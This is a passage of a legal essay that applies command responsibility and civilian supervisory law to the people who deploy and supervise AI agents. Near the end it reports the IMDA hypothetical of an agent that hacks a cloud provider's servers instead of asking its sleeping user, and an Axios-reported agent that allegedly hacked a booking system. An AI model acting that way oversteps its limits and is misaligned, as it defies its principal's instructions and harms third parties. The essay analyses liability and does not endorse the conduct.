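Before the Bemba hearing, the appeal judges asked the parties whether a commander who learns that his troops are committing crimes must withdraw them, even if this would probably mean military defeat. The judges did not answer the question in their judgment. The supervisor of an AI agent faces a milder version of this question whenever something goes wrong, because she can usually withdraw the agent, but doing so always has some drawback.

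The majority's rule on disruption gives part of an answer. It lets a commander choose the least disruptive measure that he can reasonably expect to work, so disruption matters mainly in choosing between effective measures. Suppose a payroll company's agent is due to pay 6,000 people on Friday. On Wednesday its supervisor discovers that it has sent two people's expenses to their old bank accounts. Tests confirm that the fault affects only people who changed their bank details in the past month, 90 of whom are in Friday's run. She can check those 90 payments by hand in seven and a half hours, at five minutes each, and the agent can safely pay everyone else.

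If she cannot find out what caused the two mistakes, she has no reason to expect a narrower measure to work. She should then stop the agent and pay the wages some other way, even if that is slow and expensive.

This rule could not apply to every known risk, because almost every agent commits some breaches and the supervisor would have to switch almost all of them off permanently. It makes more sense when an agent has a specific fault, or when its breach rate is higher than the firm had good reason to accept when it deployed the agent.

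A supervisor deciding whether to stop an agent should also give the company's lost sales much less weight than harm to other people. But switching an agent off can hurt people too. If it arranges transport for 300 dialysis patients, stopping it at six in the morning with nobody ready to take over could be worse than letting it run under close supervision for a few hours. The firm is partly responsible for that choice, since it could have kept enough trained staff to do the job by hand. If it dismissed them all to save money, it should not be able to use the disruption a shutdown would cause as an excuse for leaving a dangerous agent on.

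After an incident, it will nearly always be true that the supervisor could have switched the agent off, but on the majority's reasoning this does not show that she acted unreasonably. An investigator would have to establish when a diligent supervisor would have stopped the agent, and on what information. Firms can make this easier by writing stop rules in advance. For example, a rule might require the agent to be stopped if two payments go to the wrong accounts in one day, until someone finds the cause. The supervisor would then not need her director's permission to stop it, even at a busy time, and an investigator could judge the rule by what the firm knew when it wrote it.

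## Whether the superior answers for the crime or for the neglect

Courts disagree about what a superior is guilty of when he had control, had notice and did nothing. Suppose guards at a prison camp beat a man to death after the commandant has ignored a medic's warnings. On one theory, the commandant shares liability for the killing, so a court convicts him of murder. On the other, his wrong is his own neglect, and the killing shows how serious the neglect was. The choice affects his sentence and what prosecutors have to prove about causation. It also matters for AI agents, because liability for neglect, unlike shared liability, does not require a guilty subordinate, at least in principle.

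### From shared guilt to neglect

In 1439, Charles VII of France made a captain answerable for his men's offence "as if he had committed it himself". The ICTY's trial judges cited this order in their 2005 judgment on the Bosnian general Sefer Halilović. However, they held that a commander is responsible "not as though he had committed the crime himself" but for failing to do what international law required of him. They added that a court should weigh that failure in proportion to the gravity of his subordinates' crimes.

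The judges had found two answers in the post-war cases. Canadian, French and British rules treated a superior who let crimes happen as a kind of accomplice. But the tribunal that tried the Japanese admiral Soemu Toyoda spoke of a commander who had "failed in his performance of his duty". The ICTY's earlier judgments had regularly called superiors responsible for their subordinates' crimes without discussing at length what that meant.

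The Halilović passage never determined anyone's sentence. The judges acquitted Halilović because prosecutors had not proved that he controlled the troops who murdered Croat civilians in two villages. The Taipei Times (2007) reported that appeal judges upheld the acquittal that October.

In June 2006, seven months after the Halilović trial judgment, the theory affected the case of Naser Orić, who had commanded Bosnian forces at Srebrenica. His trial judges convicted him of "failure to discharge his duty as a superior" rather than of the murders and cruel treatment he had failed to prevent (Meloni 2007, *Command Responsibility*). They sentenced him to two years in prison. Prosecutors had asked for 18, and they appealed, arguing that the judges had mistaken the nature of his responsibility. Appeal judges acquitted him in 2008 on other grounds.

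Meloni thinks the tribunals ended up with a hybrid of complicity and a separate offence of neglect. It differs from ordinary complicity because prosecutors need not prove that the superior contributed to the crime, and a superior can usually be convicted on less knowledge than an accomplice. It differs from a separate offence because a commander, however badly he supervises his troops, commits no international crime until one of them does, and his sentence depends heavily on what they did. She proposes to stop looking for one theory to cover every case, because a commander who knowingly lets a massacre go ahead has done something different from one who carelessly fails to find out about it, or one who hears of it later and punishes nobody.

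### Separate offences in Germany and Canada

Germany's 2002 code of international crimes makes much the same distinctions. A superior who knowingly fails to stop a crime faces the same punishment as the person who committed it. As Meloni notes, the code treats failing to supervise and failing to report as separate offences. A superior commits the supervision offence if he could have seen the crime coming and prevented it. The maximum sentence is five years for deliberate neglect of duty and three for negligence. The offence covers civilian superiors too, but only where the danger was readily apparent. Failing to report a subordinate's crime carries up to five years.

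Canada also has a separate offence, which its war crimes statute of 2000 calls breach of responsibility. A court that convicts a commander of it does not convict him of murder or genocide, but can still sentence him to life imprisonment, even if he was criminally negligent in not knowing about the crime. A separate offence therefore does not by itself mean a lighter punishment, although Germany also limited the sentence.

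The German pattern suits AI agents better, especially its reporting offence. Suppose a hospital's agent emails 3,000 patients' records to the wrong address on a Saturday, although its manager has tested it, limited its access and read every alert. She finds out on Monday and tells nobody. She is not to blame for the leak, but her silence keeps the patients from protecting themselves against fraud. A law could penalise that silence without treating her as the cause of the leak.

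### The words "as a result of"

The causal phrase "as a result of" in Article 28 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article, which also covers a commander who only fails to report a crime afterwards. As the Čelebići judges recognised, that failure cannot have caused the crime.

Amnesty International offered the ICC a way round this in 2009. It read the Statute to mean that the commander's *responsibility* is the result of his failure, while the crimes need not be. Steiner (2016), one of the three trial judges who convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, rejected this reading in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sylvia Steiner*. She pointed to British and Canadian proposals from 1996 that used the same phrase and described the commander as an aider and abettor, who has to contribute something to the crime. The Statute's translations do not settle the matter, since the French and Chinese texts tend to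 support Amnesty's reading and the English can be read either way.

Steiner's own solution relies on the general duty a commander has, long before any crime, to keep order, set up a reporting system and check that it works. If he neglected that duty, he may have helped to cause the crime, even if the specific charge is that he failed to report it. This makes sense of the wording, but it oddly implies that a commander who ran his unit impeccably until the first murder, and then concealed it, would not be liable under Article 28.

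The ICC's judges have also disagreed about how strong the causal link must be. The strictest option, the "but-for" test, asks whether the crime would have happened anyway if the commander had done his duty. In 2009 the pre-trial judges considered this test but required only that the commander's failure had increased the risk of the crimes, because nobody can know for certain what would have happened. The trial judges agreed that meeting the but-for test would be enough but was more than the law required. Steiner accepted the increased-risk test but thought a slight increase should not count. She wanted a "high probability" that proper control would have prevented the crime, or at least changed how it was committed.

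The 2018 appeal produced no ruling on the point. According to Sadat (2018), the two dissenters followed Steiner in requiring causation. Two judges in the majority, Christine Van den Wyngaert and Howard Morrison, rejected any causal requirement in an opinion published with the judgment (ICC, 2018). In a separate opinion (ICC, 2018), the fifth judge, Chile Eboe-Osuji, considered both neglect and complicity as foundations for Article 28 and called the neglect theory awkward in Bemba's case.

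Van den Wyngaert and Morrison argued that a causal requirement would make the duty to report almost meaningless, because a commander could never be liable for failing to report a single crime or the first of a series. Some lawyers answer that unpunished crimes create a culture of impunity, which leads to more crimes. The two judges replied that prosecutors would then have to show that the later offenders knew of the first crime, knew the commander had deliberately done nothing about it, and were influenced by that inaction.

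The two judges also attacked the increased-risk test. If a commander does nothing, they said, the risk that his troops will commit crimes does not change, so he has only failed to reduce it. This argument is less convincing, because it depends on what one compares his conduct with. A lifeguard who spends the afternoon in his hut makes the beach no more dangerous than a beach with no lifeguard, but more dangerous than it would be if he did his job, and parents let their children swim there because they assume he is doing it. The judges' position is also hard to reconcile with an earlier passage of their opinion, where they say that a court must establish "which role the accused played in bringing about each of the crimes".

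Their objection is even weaker when a firm deploys an AI agent. The agent would pose no risk if the firm had not started it, so leaving out a safeguard is part of creating the danger.

The tests can also be applied to agents with numbers. Suppose an agent makes a large unauthorised payment in 10 of every 1,000 runs. A second check would stop six of those ten, but the agent's supervisor forgets to turn it on, and one such payment goes out. Her mistake raised the risk from 4 in 1,000 to 10 in 1,000, which is enough under the increased-risk test. If nothing else is known about the payment, the chance that the check would have stopped it is (10 − 4) ÷ 10, or 60%. That is probably too low for Steiner's test, and it would leave a reasonable doubt under the but-for test. If the check stopped 99% of bad payments, Steiner's test would be easy to meet.

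If a firm has kept the agent's inputs and settings, an investigator can often do better than an average by running the same task a hundred times with the check on and counting how often the payment gets through. The pre-trial judges thought it impractical to predict what would have happened if a commander had done his duty, and they were surely right about war, but an agent's task can be repeated. A civilian rule could use this evidence when a victim claims compensation, but a fine for leaving the check off should not depend on it, since turning off a safeguard is careless whether or not it would have stopped the payment.

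### Convicting the careless of an intentional crime

The strongest objection to shared liability is that it can convict people of crimes they never intended. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. But under Article 28, a military commander who should have known that his men were committing genocide, and did not, can be responsible for it without that intent. "Whoops, I Committed Genocide!", an article by the lawyer David Nersessian, discusses this problem.

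As Spadaro notes, the legal scholars Mirjan Damaška, Allison Danner and Jenny Martinez saw a gap between what such a superior did and what a court convicts him of. Convictions for failing to punish especially troubled Damaška. In a passage Steiner quotes, Damaška objects that the superior is disgraced "for heinous conduct to which he has in no way contributed" and faces the same range of sentences as the killers.

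These critics think superiors should be punished, but they object to the label given to the offence and to the sentence. Spadaro cites Damaška, and Danner and Martinez, for the widely shared moral view that people who fail to use their position to keep subordinates within the law should be held responsible for that failure.

Darryl Robinson, a Canadian law professor, has offered the fullest defence of the "should have known" standard. He agrees with the critics that a superior should not be party to a crime he did not contribute to, and he faults the ad hoc tribunals for abandoning causation. But he thinks a causal contribution and gross negligence can together justify a conviction, because a superior is an accessory and accessories need not share the main offender's intent. He also argues that ignorance is not always less blameworthy than knowledge. An officer who cares so little about civilians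 that he never asks what his troops are doing may be worse than one who gets a report, hesitates and acts too late.

Another part of the defence is that a commander has accepted the unusual job of leading armed people whom the army has trained to kill, and civilians in their path depend on his vigilance. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, makes a similar argument from the US Navy's custom of holding captains responsible for their crews. The Navy, he writes, does not punish captains for every failure, but removes those who have not built a crew "capable of acting responsibly without constant supervision".

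Robinson argues convincingly that gross negligence by a commander can be a serious crime, but less convincingly that the crime should be called genocide. Lawyers may understand that the superior is only an accessory, but most people who hear that a court has convicted a man over a genocide will assume he wanted it. The German code can punish a careless officer without creating that impression. Van den Wyngaert and Morrison came close to the German view when they said that a commander who should have known is blamed for "not monitoring his or her subordinates adequately", rather than for failing to take particular measures against the crime.

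The argument from accepting command also supports a strict duty better than it supports conviction for a particular crime. Filler's captain loses her ship but does not go to prison. The argument also assumes that she wanted the post, trained for years to hold it and has real authority on board. An employee whose manager adds "AI agent supervisor" to her job description has accepted much less. The argument applies more strongly to the executive who decided to use the agents, expected to profit from them and could have said no.

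### Neglect without a guilty machine

Shared liability is hard to apply to AI agents because an agent probably cannot commit a crime for its supervisor to share. Liability for neglect avoids this problem if a legislature defines the neglect directly. For example, if it were an offence to leave a payment agent running after a clear warning, nobody would need to ask what the agent intended.

Existing law does not go that far. Even in the Halilović judgment, the superior's neglect was criminal only because subordinates had committed crimes, and the German supervision offence has the same condition. So a court could not apply Article 28 to machines simply by adopting the neglect theory, which transfers well only as a model for new rules.

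A new rule would also need its own measure of seriousness, because there would be no underlying crime, such as murder or theft, against which to weigh the neglect. Using the harm as the measure would make the penalty depend heavily on luck. Suppose two supervisors, whose agents have access to the same funds, each ignore the same kind of alert for a day. One agent sends £40 to the wrong account and the other sends £400,000, only because different invoices arrived. The supervisors took the same risk, but the second would face a much heavier penalty.

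A fairer rule would set a supervisor's penalty by the risk she could see at the time, and the firm's bill by the harm that followed. If she ignored an alert showing a 1 in 100 chance of losing £400,000, she ignored an expected loss of £4,000, whether or not the money was later lost. The firm is better placed to bear losses that depend on luck, since it chose to use the agent and can insure itself.

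The drawback of the neglect theory is that victims may see less accountability than they expected. When a soldier murders a villager, a court can convict him of murder and his commander of neglect, so the two verdicts cover both wrongs. When an AI agent is at fault, there is no subordinate to convict. Suppose a benefits office uses an agent that wrongly stops a disabled man's payments, and he loses his home. The agent's supervisor, who left a warning unread, pays a fine for inadequate supervision. The man may reasonably feel that no one has answered for the loss of his home.

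The office worker did not decide to make him homeless, so she should not be given a graver label just because nobody else can be. A verdict implying that she made that decision would give him a false account of what happened. As with the widows whose pensions stopped, a better response is to make the organisation explain what its agent did and put it right.

### Unpredictable and unpunishable

Crootof (2016) argues in *War torts* that if an autonomous weapon commits a serious violation and no person acted intentionally or recklessly, then no one "can--or should--be held criminally liable". She thinks command responsibility cannot fill the gap, because a commander cannot punish a weapon and will find it hard to prevent what he cannot foresee. She would instead make states pay for the harm, much as a civil court makes a company pay damages.

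The point about punishment is the weaker of the two. Crootof explains that a superior's failure to punish matters because he appears to condone the crime and may encourage others to repeat it. A supervisor's silence does not encourage an AI agent to repeat a fault, and she can still correct it. Her inability to punish the agent does not make it unfair to blame her for failing to correct the fault.

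The point about prediction is stronger, but it depends on what the person had to predict. It would be unjust to convict a supervisor of killing a patient because an agent changed a drug dose in a way that no test had suggested was possible. The case is different if the hospital knew that the agent behaved erratically with unfamiliar drugs and let it set doses anyway. The hospital could then have foreseen that a patient might be harmed, even if nobody could have said which one. Filler goes further and argues that people should not use a system in a setting where they cannot reliably understand how it will behave, and that those who authorise its use there remain to blame.

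Crootof accepts much of this, since she would prosecute someone who recklessly used a weapon in a city when it could not tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Her argument and Filler's differ mainly on ordinary carelessness, where somebody should have tested the system but did not think to. She quotes the Red Cross commentary on the Geneva Conventions' protocols, which says that failing to take precautions or seek precise information can deserve "at least" disciplinary sanctions. That seems about right for an office too, since it allows for a fine or the loss of a licence and keeps prison for people who knew of the danger.

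Crootof's argument therefore holds against convicting people for what the machine did, but it is much weaker against penalising them for how they used it. It is also weaker for people higher up in an organisation, because the people who bought the agent could have asked for more tests, while the person on the night shift may have no way to predict its behaviour.

### Who absorbs the blame

Even a fair rule can put the blame on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe an operator who takes the blame for an automated system despite having little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the organisation behind it.

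Filler sees the same danger in armies. Operators may be unable to intervene in practice, while senior leaders plead that they lacked knowledge or control. Accountability then falls more on the lower ranks than on senior leaders, which he calls "moral car washing".

Suppose an insurance company uses 30 agents to settle claims. The directors choose the cheapest model, raise the limit for automatic payment from £500 to £5,000 and end the second review. They make a junior claims clerk the agents' supervisor. One night an agent rejects 200 valid claims after a flood. The log shows that the clerk acknowledged an alert at 11:42 p.m. and did nothing for an hour. It has no record of the meeting at which the directors ended the second review.

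Good records can make this worse. If the company has tied each agent's identity to a named person, as Singapore's framework suggests, that name will be the clerk's. Filler warns against confusing the ability to trace what a system did with deciding who is accountable for it. An investigator who has only the agent's log will see the clerk's decisions in detail but not anyone else's. The company should also have to record who approved the agent, what tests they saw and which safeguards they removed.

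Shared liability works badly here because it depends on how each person is connected to the same wrong, and the clerk's connection is the easiest to see. Liability for neglect allows a separate charge for each failure. The directors failed to keep a safeguard, and the clerk may have neglected an alert.

Van den Wyngaert and Morrison describe how such duties should vary with rank. The immediate commander has the main duty to control the soldiers. A general may normally rely on that commander, but must make sure he is competent and support or replace him if he is not. If a court convicts the general over a soldier's crime, it does so because he failed to monitor the officers in between.

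The two judges put the main duty on the immediate commander because he can watch his troops and control them. The clerk is the person nearest the agents, but if she cannot watch and control all 30, that reason for singling her out does not apply. The directors had a duty to make sure that their supervisor could supervise, so her inability is evidence of their neglect. The judges were worried about courts that automatically convict the most senior person, but when their view is applied to a company, the more likely mistake is to blame only the most junior.

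The rule may also describe a job that nobody could do. People who monitor machines get tired and can trust them too much, so even a sound theory of command responsibility is of little use if it assumes a supervisor who does neither. The two judges insisted that the law does "not ask the impossible of the military commander". If nobody can perform the duty, the supervisor is in practice strictly liable, even if the statute doesn't call it that.

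This is a reason to base the duty on what people can do, rather than to give up on it. A firm could measure that by planting 100 harmless faults in its agents' work over a month and counting how many its trained supervisors notice. If they usually catch 95, a supervisor who misses an obvious one should have to explain why. If they usually catch 30, anyone in the same job would probably have missed it too, and the directors who read the results and leave the arrangement unchanged are the ones who knew that supervision was failing.

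## Supervisors' duties in existing civilian law

Company directors who know that supervision is failing and do nothing can already be held legally responsible under civilian law. So can supermarket executives, stockbrokers, bank managers and partners in law firms. Legislators and judges wrote most of these rules with human staff in mind, but some would need little change to cover AI agents.

| Rule | Who is bound | Control required | Knowledge required | Defence | Penalty |
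| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible corporate officers (US food and drug law) | Executives and managers | Authority to prevent or correct the violation | None | They were powerless to prevent it | A fine, or up to a year in prison for a first offence |
| Failure to supervise (US securities law) | Stockbroking firms and their supervisors | The offender was subject to their supervision | None, if the supervision was unreasonable | They followed sound procedures and had no reason to think the procedures were failing | Censure, suspension, ban or fine |
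| Senior managers (UK financial services) | Managers in posts that need a regulator's approval | Responsibility for the activity in which the firm broke a rule | None, if they did less than the post reasonably required | They took reasonable steps | Censure, ban or unlimited fine |
| Supervising lawyers (American Bar Association model rules) | Partners, managers and direct supervisors | Managerial or supervisory authority | None for failing to make reasonable efforts; actual knowledge to answer for someone else's conduct | They made reasonable efforts | From a reprimand to disbarment |
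| Oversight by directors (Delaware company law) | Directors and senior officers | A seat on the board, or charge of a department | Conscious neglect | They tried in good faith to set up and watch a reporting system | Damages, usually paid to the company |

Of the rules in the table, American food and drug law depends least on what a supervisor knew, yet it is the only one under which she can be imprisoned.

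### Rodents in a warehouse

The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975), concerned the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In April 1970, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to John Park about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971, FDA inspectors found signs of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse too. Park asked the vice president for legal affairs about the problem and was told that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with it. Park thought there was nothing more constructive he could do. When inspectors returned in March 1972, the warehouse was cleaner, but rodents were still getting at the food.

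Acme pleaded guilty. A jury convicted Park on all five counts, and the court fined him $50 on each. An appeal court reversed the conviction because the trial judge had not told the jury to look for wrongful action by Park himself. The Supreme Court restored it by six votes to three, holding that people with authority in a food company must seek out and remedy violations and, above all, put measures in place to prevent them.

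Park said he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". Prosecutors responded by citing the letter about Philadelphia, because largely the same people were responsible for both warehouses. The letter therefore served much the same purpose as evidence of notice in command responsibility, although the prosecution did not strictly need to prove notice.

The offence was letting food become contaminated while holding it for sale. Rodents had contaminated the food, and prosecutors did not have to prove that any employee had committed a crime. A legislature could apply the same rule to an executive whose AI agent deletes medical records without approval.

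The doctrine goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's 1943 decision in *United States v. Dotterweich*. A jury could not agree on whether a drug company was guilty of shipping misbranded and adulterated drugs, but convicted its president on all three counts. The Court upheld his conviction five to four. As UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, summarises it, he had "a responsible share in the furtherance of the transaction which the statute outlaws". Frank Murphy wrote the dissent, objecting that guilt is personal, and Wiley Rutledge joined him. Both also dissented in Yamashita's case just over two years later.

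The Court later partly answered Murphy in Park. According to the headnotes in the FDA's published copy of the judgment, an officer may argue that he was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation. He must produce some evidence of this, and the prosecution must then prove that he had that power.

Courts have read this defence narrowly. In 1976 a federal appeals court refused it to Y. Hata, a Honolulu food company that had birds getting into its warehouse. The company was waiting for materials to build a wire cage around the food, but the judges thought it could have come up with the cage much sooner. That reasoning would help assign responsibility for agents that nobody can stop. A firm that bought an agent without an off switch could not argue that it was powerless on the day of the accident if it could have insisted on a switch before buying. Under Article 28, by contrast, the lack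 of control at the time of the accident might excuse everyone.

The doctrine can lead to prison as well as a $50 fine. Jack and Peter DeCoster, a father and son who ran an Iowa egg business, pleaded guilty as responsible officers after a salmonella outbreak in 2010 made thousands of people ill. They did not admit to knowing that the eggs were contaminated. Each was sentenced to three months in prison, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016. Imprisoning the owner of an egg business without proof of knowledge is hard to justify, and it would be harder to justify for an employee who has inherited responsibility for 20 AI agents.

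### Following the procedures

American securities law has a more lenient rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can discipline a stockbroking firm, or someone who works for one, for failing "reasonably to supervise" another person who breaks securities law. The statute provides a defence with two conditions. The firm must have had procedures, and a system for applying them, that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect such violations as far as practicable. The supervisor must also have done what the procedures required of her, without reasonable cause to believe that others were ignoring them.

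Supervisors often lose this defence by failing to act on what they hear. In April 1991 Paul Mozer, who ran government bond trading at Salomon Brothers, admitted to his boss that he had submitted a false bid for $3.15 billion of Treasury notes. The firm's chief executive, its president and its chief legal officer soon learned of it too. They agreed that somebody should tell the government, but for months nobody did, and Mozer stayed in his job and broke the rules again. In a 1992 settlement the chief executive, John Gutfreund, accepted a $100,000 penalty and a ban on running a securities firm.

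The SEC also said that the chief legal officer, who did not normally supervise traders, shared responsibility for the response once the others had brought him in to deal with the problem. In its view, a supervisor is someone with enough responsibility, ability or authority to affect the employee's conduct. This test resembles effective control but is looser, because a person can affect someone's conduct without being able to stop it.

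The defence would suit the supervisor of an AI agent well. Suppose her firm's procedures require her to read 200 log entries a day and to stop the agent after two wrong payments. If she follows both procedures and the agent makes one bad payment that neither could have caught, the defence protects her. She loses that protection if she knows that the night shift never reads its 200 entries. But the existing offence requires "another person" to have broken the law, and an AI agent is not a person. The offence therefore has the same gap as Article 28, unless the agent's act also puts the firm or somebody in it in breach.

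The UK rule for senior managers avoids the gap. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator must show that the *firm* broke a requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity, and that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. The test is the same whether a clerk or a computer put the firm in breach. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) note in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that the Financial Conduct Authority's earlier publications suggested it would be unlikely to accept an AI's autonomy as a defence when a firm fails its customers. The Authority's 2026 Mills Review left the matter to future reform of liability rules.

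Regulators have used a closely related conduct rule against a manager who relied too much on a supplier. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform that a sister company had built with the help of dozens of subcontractors. The move failed, and many customers could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed the supplier properly. A manager who deploys an AI agent on the vendor's assurance that it is ready is in much the same position.

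### The assistant who is not a lawyer

The American Bar Association's model rules, which most US states have adopted in some form, require lawyers to supervise junior lawyers and other assistants. Rule 5.3 covers assistants who are not lawyers. Because the rules do not bind these assistants, it makes the lawyer responsible for conduct that would be a violation "if engaged in by a lawyer". The lawyer is responsible only if they ordered or knowingly ratified the conduct, or if they had authority over the assistant, learned of the conduct in time to avoid or reduce its consequences, and failed to take reasonable action.

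This is probably the neatest existing solution to the problem of a subordinate that cannot commit an offence. In 2012 the Association changed the rule's title from nonlawyer "assistants" to nonlawyer "assistance", which fits software more naturally. Its Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies the supervisory rules to generative AI. Managers must set clear policies on its use, and supervisors must make sure that people are trained and follow those policies.

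Comparing the agent to a hypothetical lawyer works less well when the rule concerns a state of mind. If an agent attaches a client's medical records to a public court filing, the comparison is simple because a lawyer who carelessly did the same would clearly have broken the rules. But lawyers must not *knowingly* make a false statement to a court. If an agent invents a precedent, someone has to decide whether the hypothetical lawyer knew it was false, and they cannot determine that from the agent's conduct.

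In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known case of invented precedents, the judge did not face this difficulty because he could assess the lawyers' conduct. One lawyer had used ChatGPT to research a brief, and a colleague signed it without reading the cases it cited. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on both lawyers and their firm. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, compares such a lawyer to a professional who takes a consultant's advice and has a duty to question it. Yao would shift some of the blame to the developer if the software presented made-up cases as retrieved ones, with no sources and no warning. The comparison is fair, but a lawyer can look up a case in minutes, while an employee often has no equally easy way to check what an agent has done.

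### What the board has to hear

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts decided the *Caremark* case in 1996. Under the *Caremark* test, directors breach their duty of oversight if they make no attempt to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they have one and consciously ignore what it reports. Because carelessness is not enough, the test is close to the conscious disregard in Article 28(b), except that having no reporting system can itself be the breach.

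That exception removes part of the reward for not looking. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board apparently had no system for hearing about food safety, one of the most important risks for an ice cream company. The directors of a payments company might face a similar suit if they never ask for a report on the agents that move its customers' money. In 2023 a Delaware judge held that senior officers have the same duty within their own departments and must pass serious warnings to their superiors.

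These cases do little to help people outside the company. Shareholders usually sue on the company's behalf, so the company receives any damages, and the people who ate the ice cream have to bring their own claims.

### The EU's rules for deployers

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act is the closest thing to command responsibility in law written for AI. It applies to organisations that use "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or deciding who gets credit. They must follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with real authority, monitor the system and keep its logs. If they have reason to think the system may put people's health, safety or rights at risk, they must suspend its use and tell the developer and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents.

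So the Act includes duties to prevent, to stop and to report, with a trigger ("reason to consider") that resembles "had reason to know". Reed and colleagues note that most of these are duties of care, but the duty to suspend is absolute. A deployer with reason to think the system is dangerous cannot excuse a failure to suspend it by saying that the deployer was busy or chose a less disruptive measure. Bemba's judges allowed a commander to choose the less disruptive measure.

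Article 26 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, regulators can already fine companies that fail to disclose certain AI interactions or to label AI-generated content. A separate product-liability directive covers defective AI systems placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026, but it applies mainly to manufacturers, not supervisors.

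Even once it applies, Article 26 will have two large gaps. First, it binds the organisation but imposes no penalty on the individual who ignored the warning. The organisation can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Second, it does not cover agents outside the high-risk categories. An agent that pays suppliers can lose a lot of money without being high-risk under the Act. Reed and colleagues add that the Act's detailed list of processes encourages box-ticking. An inspector can confirm that a firm has trained its overseers without finding out whether they notice problems.

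### The agent that hacked a server

Singapore has so far chosen to study the problem. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) is a discussion paper based on a working group of more than 20 lawyers, academics and officials, including members from Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covers only private law, meaning who has to compensate whom, and recommends no particular policy.

In the paper's central example, Alice uses a personal-assistant agent from Company Y and stores her card details in a document with a cloud provider, Z. Whenever she gives the agent a new task, she tells it to ask before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. She asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into Z's servers to get the document, although Z has taken industry-standard security measures. The hack disrupts Z's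 business, and the agent accidentally publishes other customers' files, which leads to identity theft against some of those customers. The agent's written reasoning shows that it considered the hack a high-impact action and would have consulted Alice, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

Axios reports that an Australian man asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class.

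IMDA sets out what each party controlled and what it might reasonably have done. The model's developer could have trained it to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and disclosed how often it fails to do so. Company Y could have tested the agent, built in proper approval features and warned of the remaining risks. The maker of the browser tool is harder to blame, because the tool did exactly what the agent told it to. The group was unsure how closely Alice should have watched the agent. It proposed judging her by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", and recognised that constantly monitoring an agent meant to do almost anything would be a heavy burden.

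A negligence claim would face several obstacles. Company Y might not have a close enough relationship with Z to owe it a duty of care. It would be difficult and expensive to prove whether the training, the design or the prompt caused the hack. A court might also consider hacking too remote from the business of booking classes. On remoteness, the group noted that the *type* of harm generally has to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it came about. A firm that deploys a trading agent can foresee that the agent might lose people's money, though it may not foresee that the agent will steal from other accounts. Some members went further and argued that everybody knows agents are unpredictable, so anyone who uses one accepts the risk. Taken literally, that would make almost everything foreseeable and come close to strict liability.

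The group also considered open strict liability, in which one party could pay the victim and then recover the money from whoever was to blame. This would spare Z and the other victims a technical dispute between companies. Critics in the group feared open-ended claims and thought the rule would treat careful firms no better than careless ones. Possible compromises were a cap on damages, or a rule limited to high-risk uses or consumer products. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

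Under command responsibility, Alice would almost certainly not be liable, because she had no warning that her agent might hack anyone and had told it to ask first. Company Y's liability depends on what it knew about the agent. If Y's tests showed that the agent sometimes ignored such instructions, Y had notice and could have installed a block.

But IMDA raises the possibility that the hack happened even though everyone took reasonable care. Command responsibility does not help Z in that case, because it is a doctrine about blame. Only a rule about compensation can determine who bears the loss.

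### Whom to hold liable

An AI agent's autonomy is unlikely to be a complete excuse for the people behind it. Yao notes that a California law, AB 316, bars developers and users of AI from using its autonomy as a standalone defence. After its scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, the Dutch tax authority similarly argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The data protection authority rejected this argument, according to Reed and colleagues. It is harder to decide which of several people and companies should be held responsible.

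In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) draws on the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, but does not claim that it applies directly to software. He quotes a warning that a rule based on control would let operators escape liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate". Writers on weapons worry about the same loophole. Kolt would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right.

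Those criteria are good for deciding how much a company should pay, but not for deciding how to punish a supervisor. If two developers could both have prevented the harm, it makes sense for the richer one to pay more. But one office worker should not be fined more heavily than another because her employer has more money. An individual's punishment should depend only on her ability to prevent the harm and on what she knew.

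Kolt also borrows a rule that holds principals liable for negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling" an agent. The rule covers most stages of an AI agent's use, including its selection, which command responsibility largely ignores. He is less comfortable with the requirement that the harm be foreseeable, because AI agents are so unpredictable. Agency law also partly addresses Alice's problem, since it lets a human agent appoint a subagent without permission in an emergency if he cannot reach his principal. Alice's agent reasoned along similar lines, but a full class does not qualify as an emergency.

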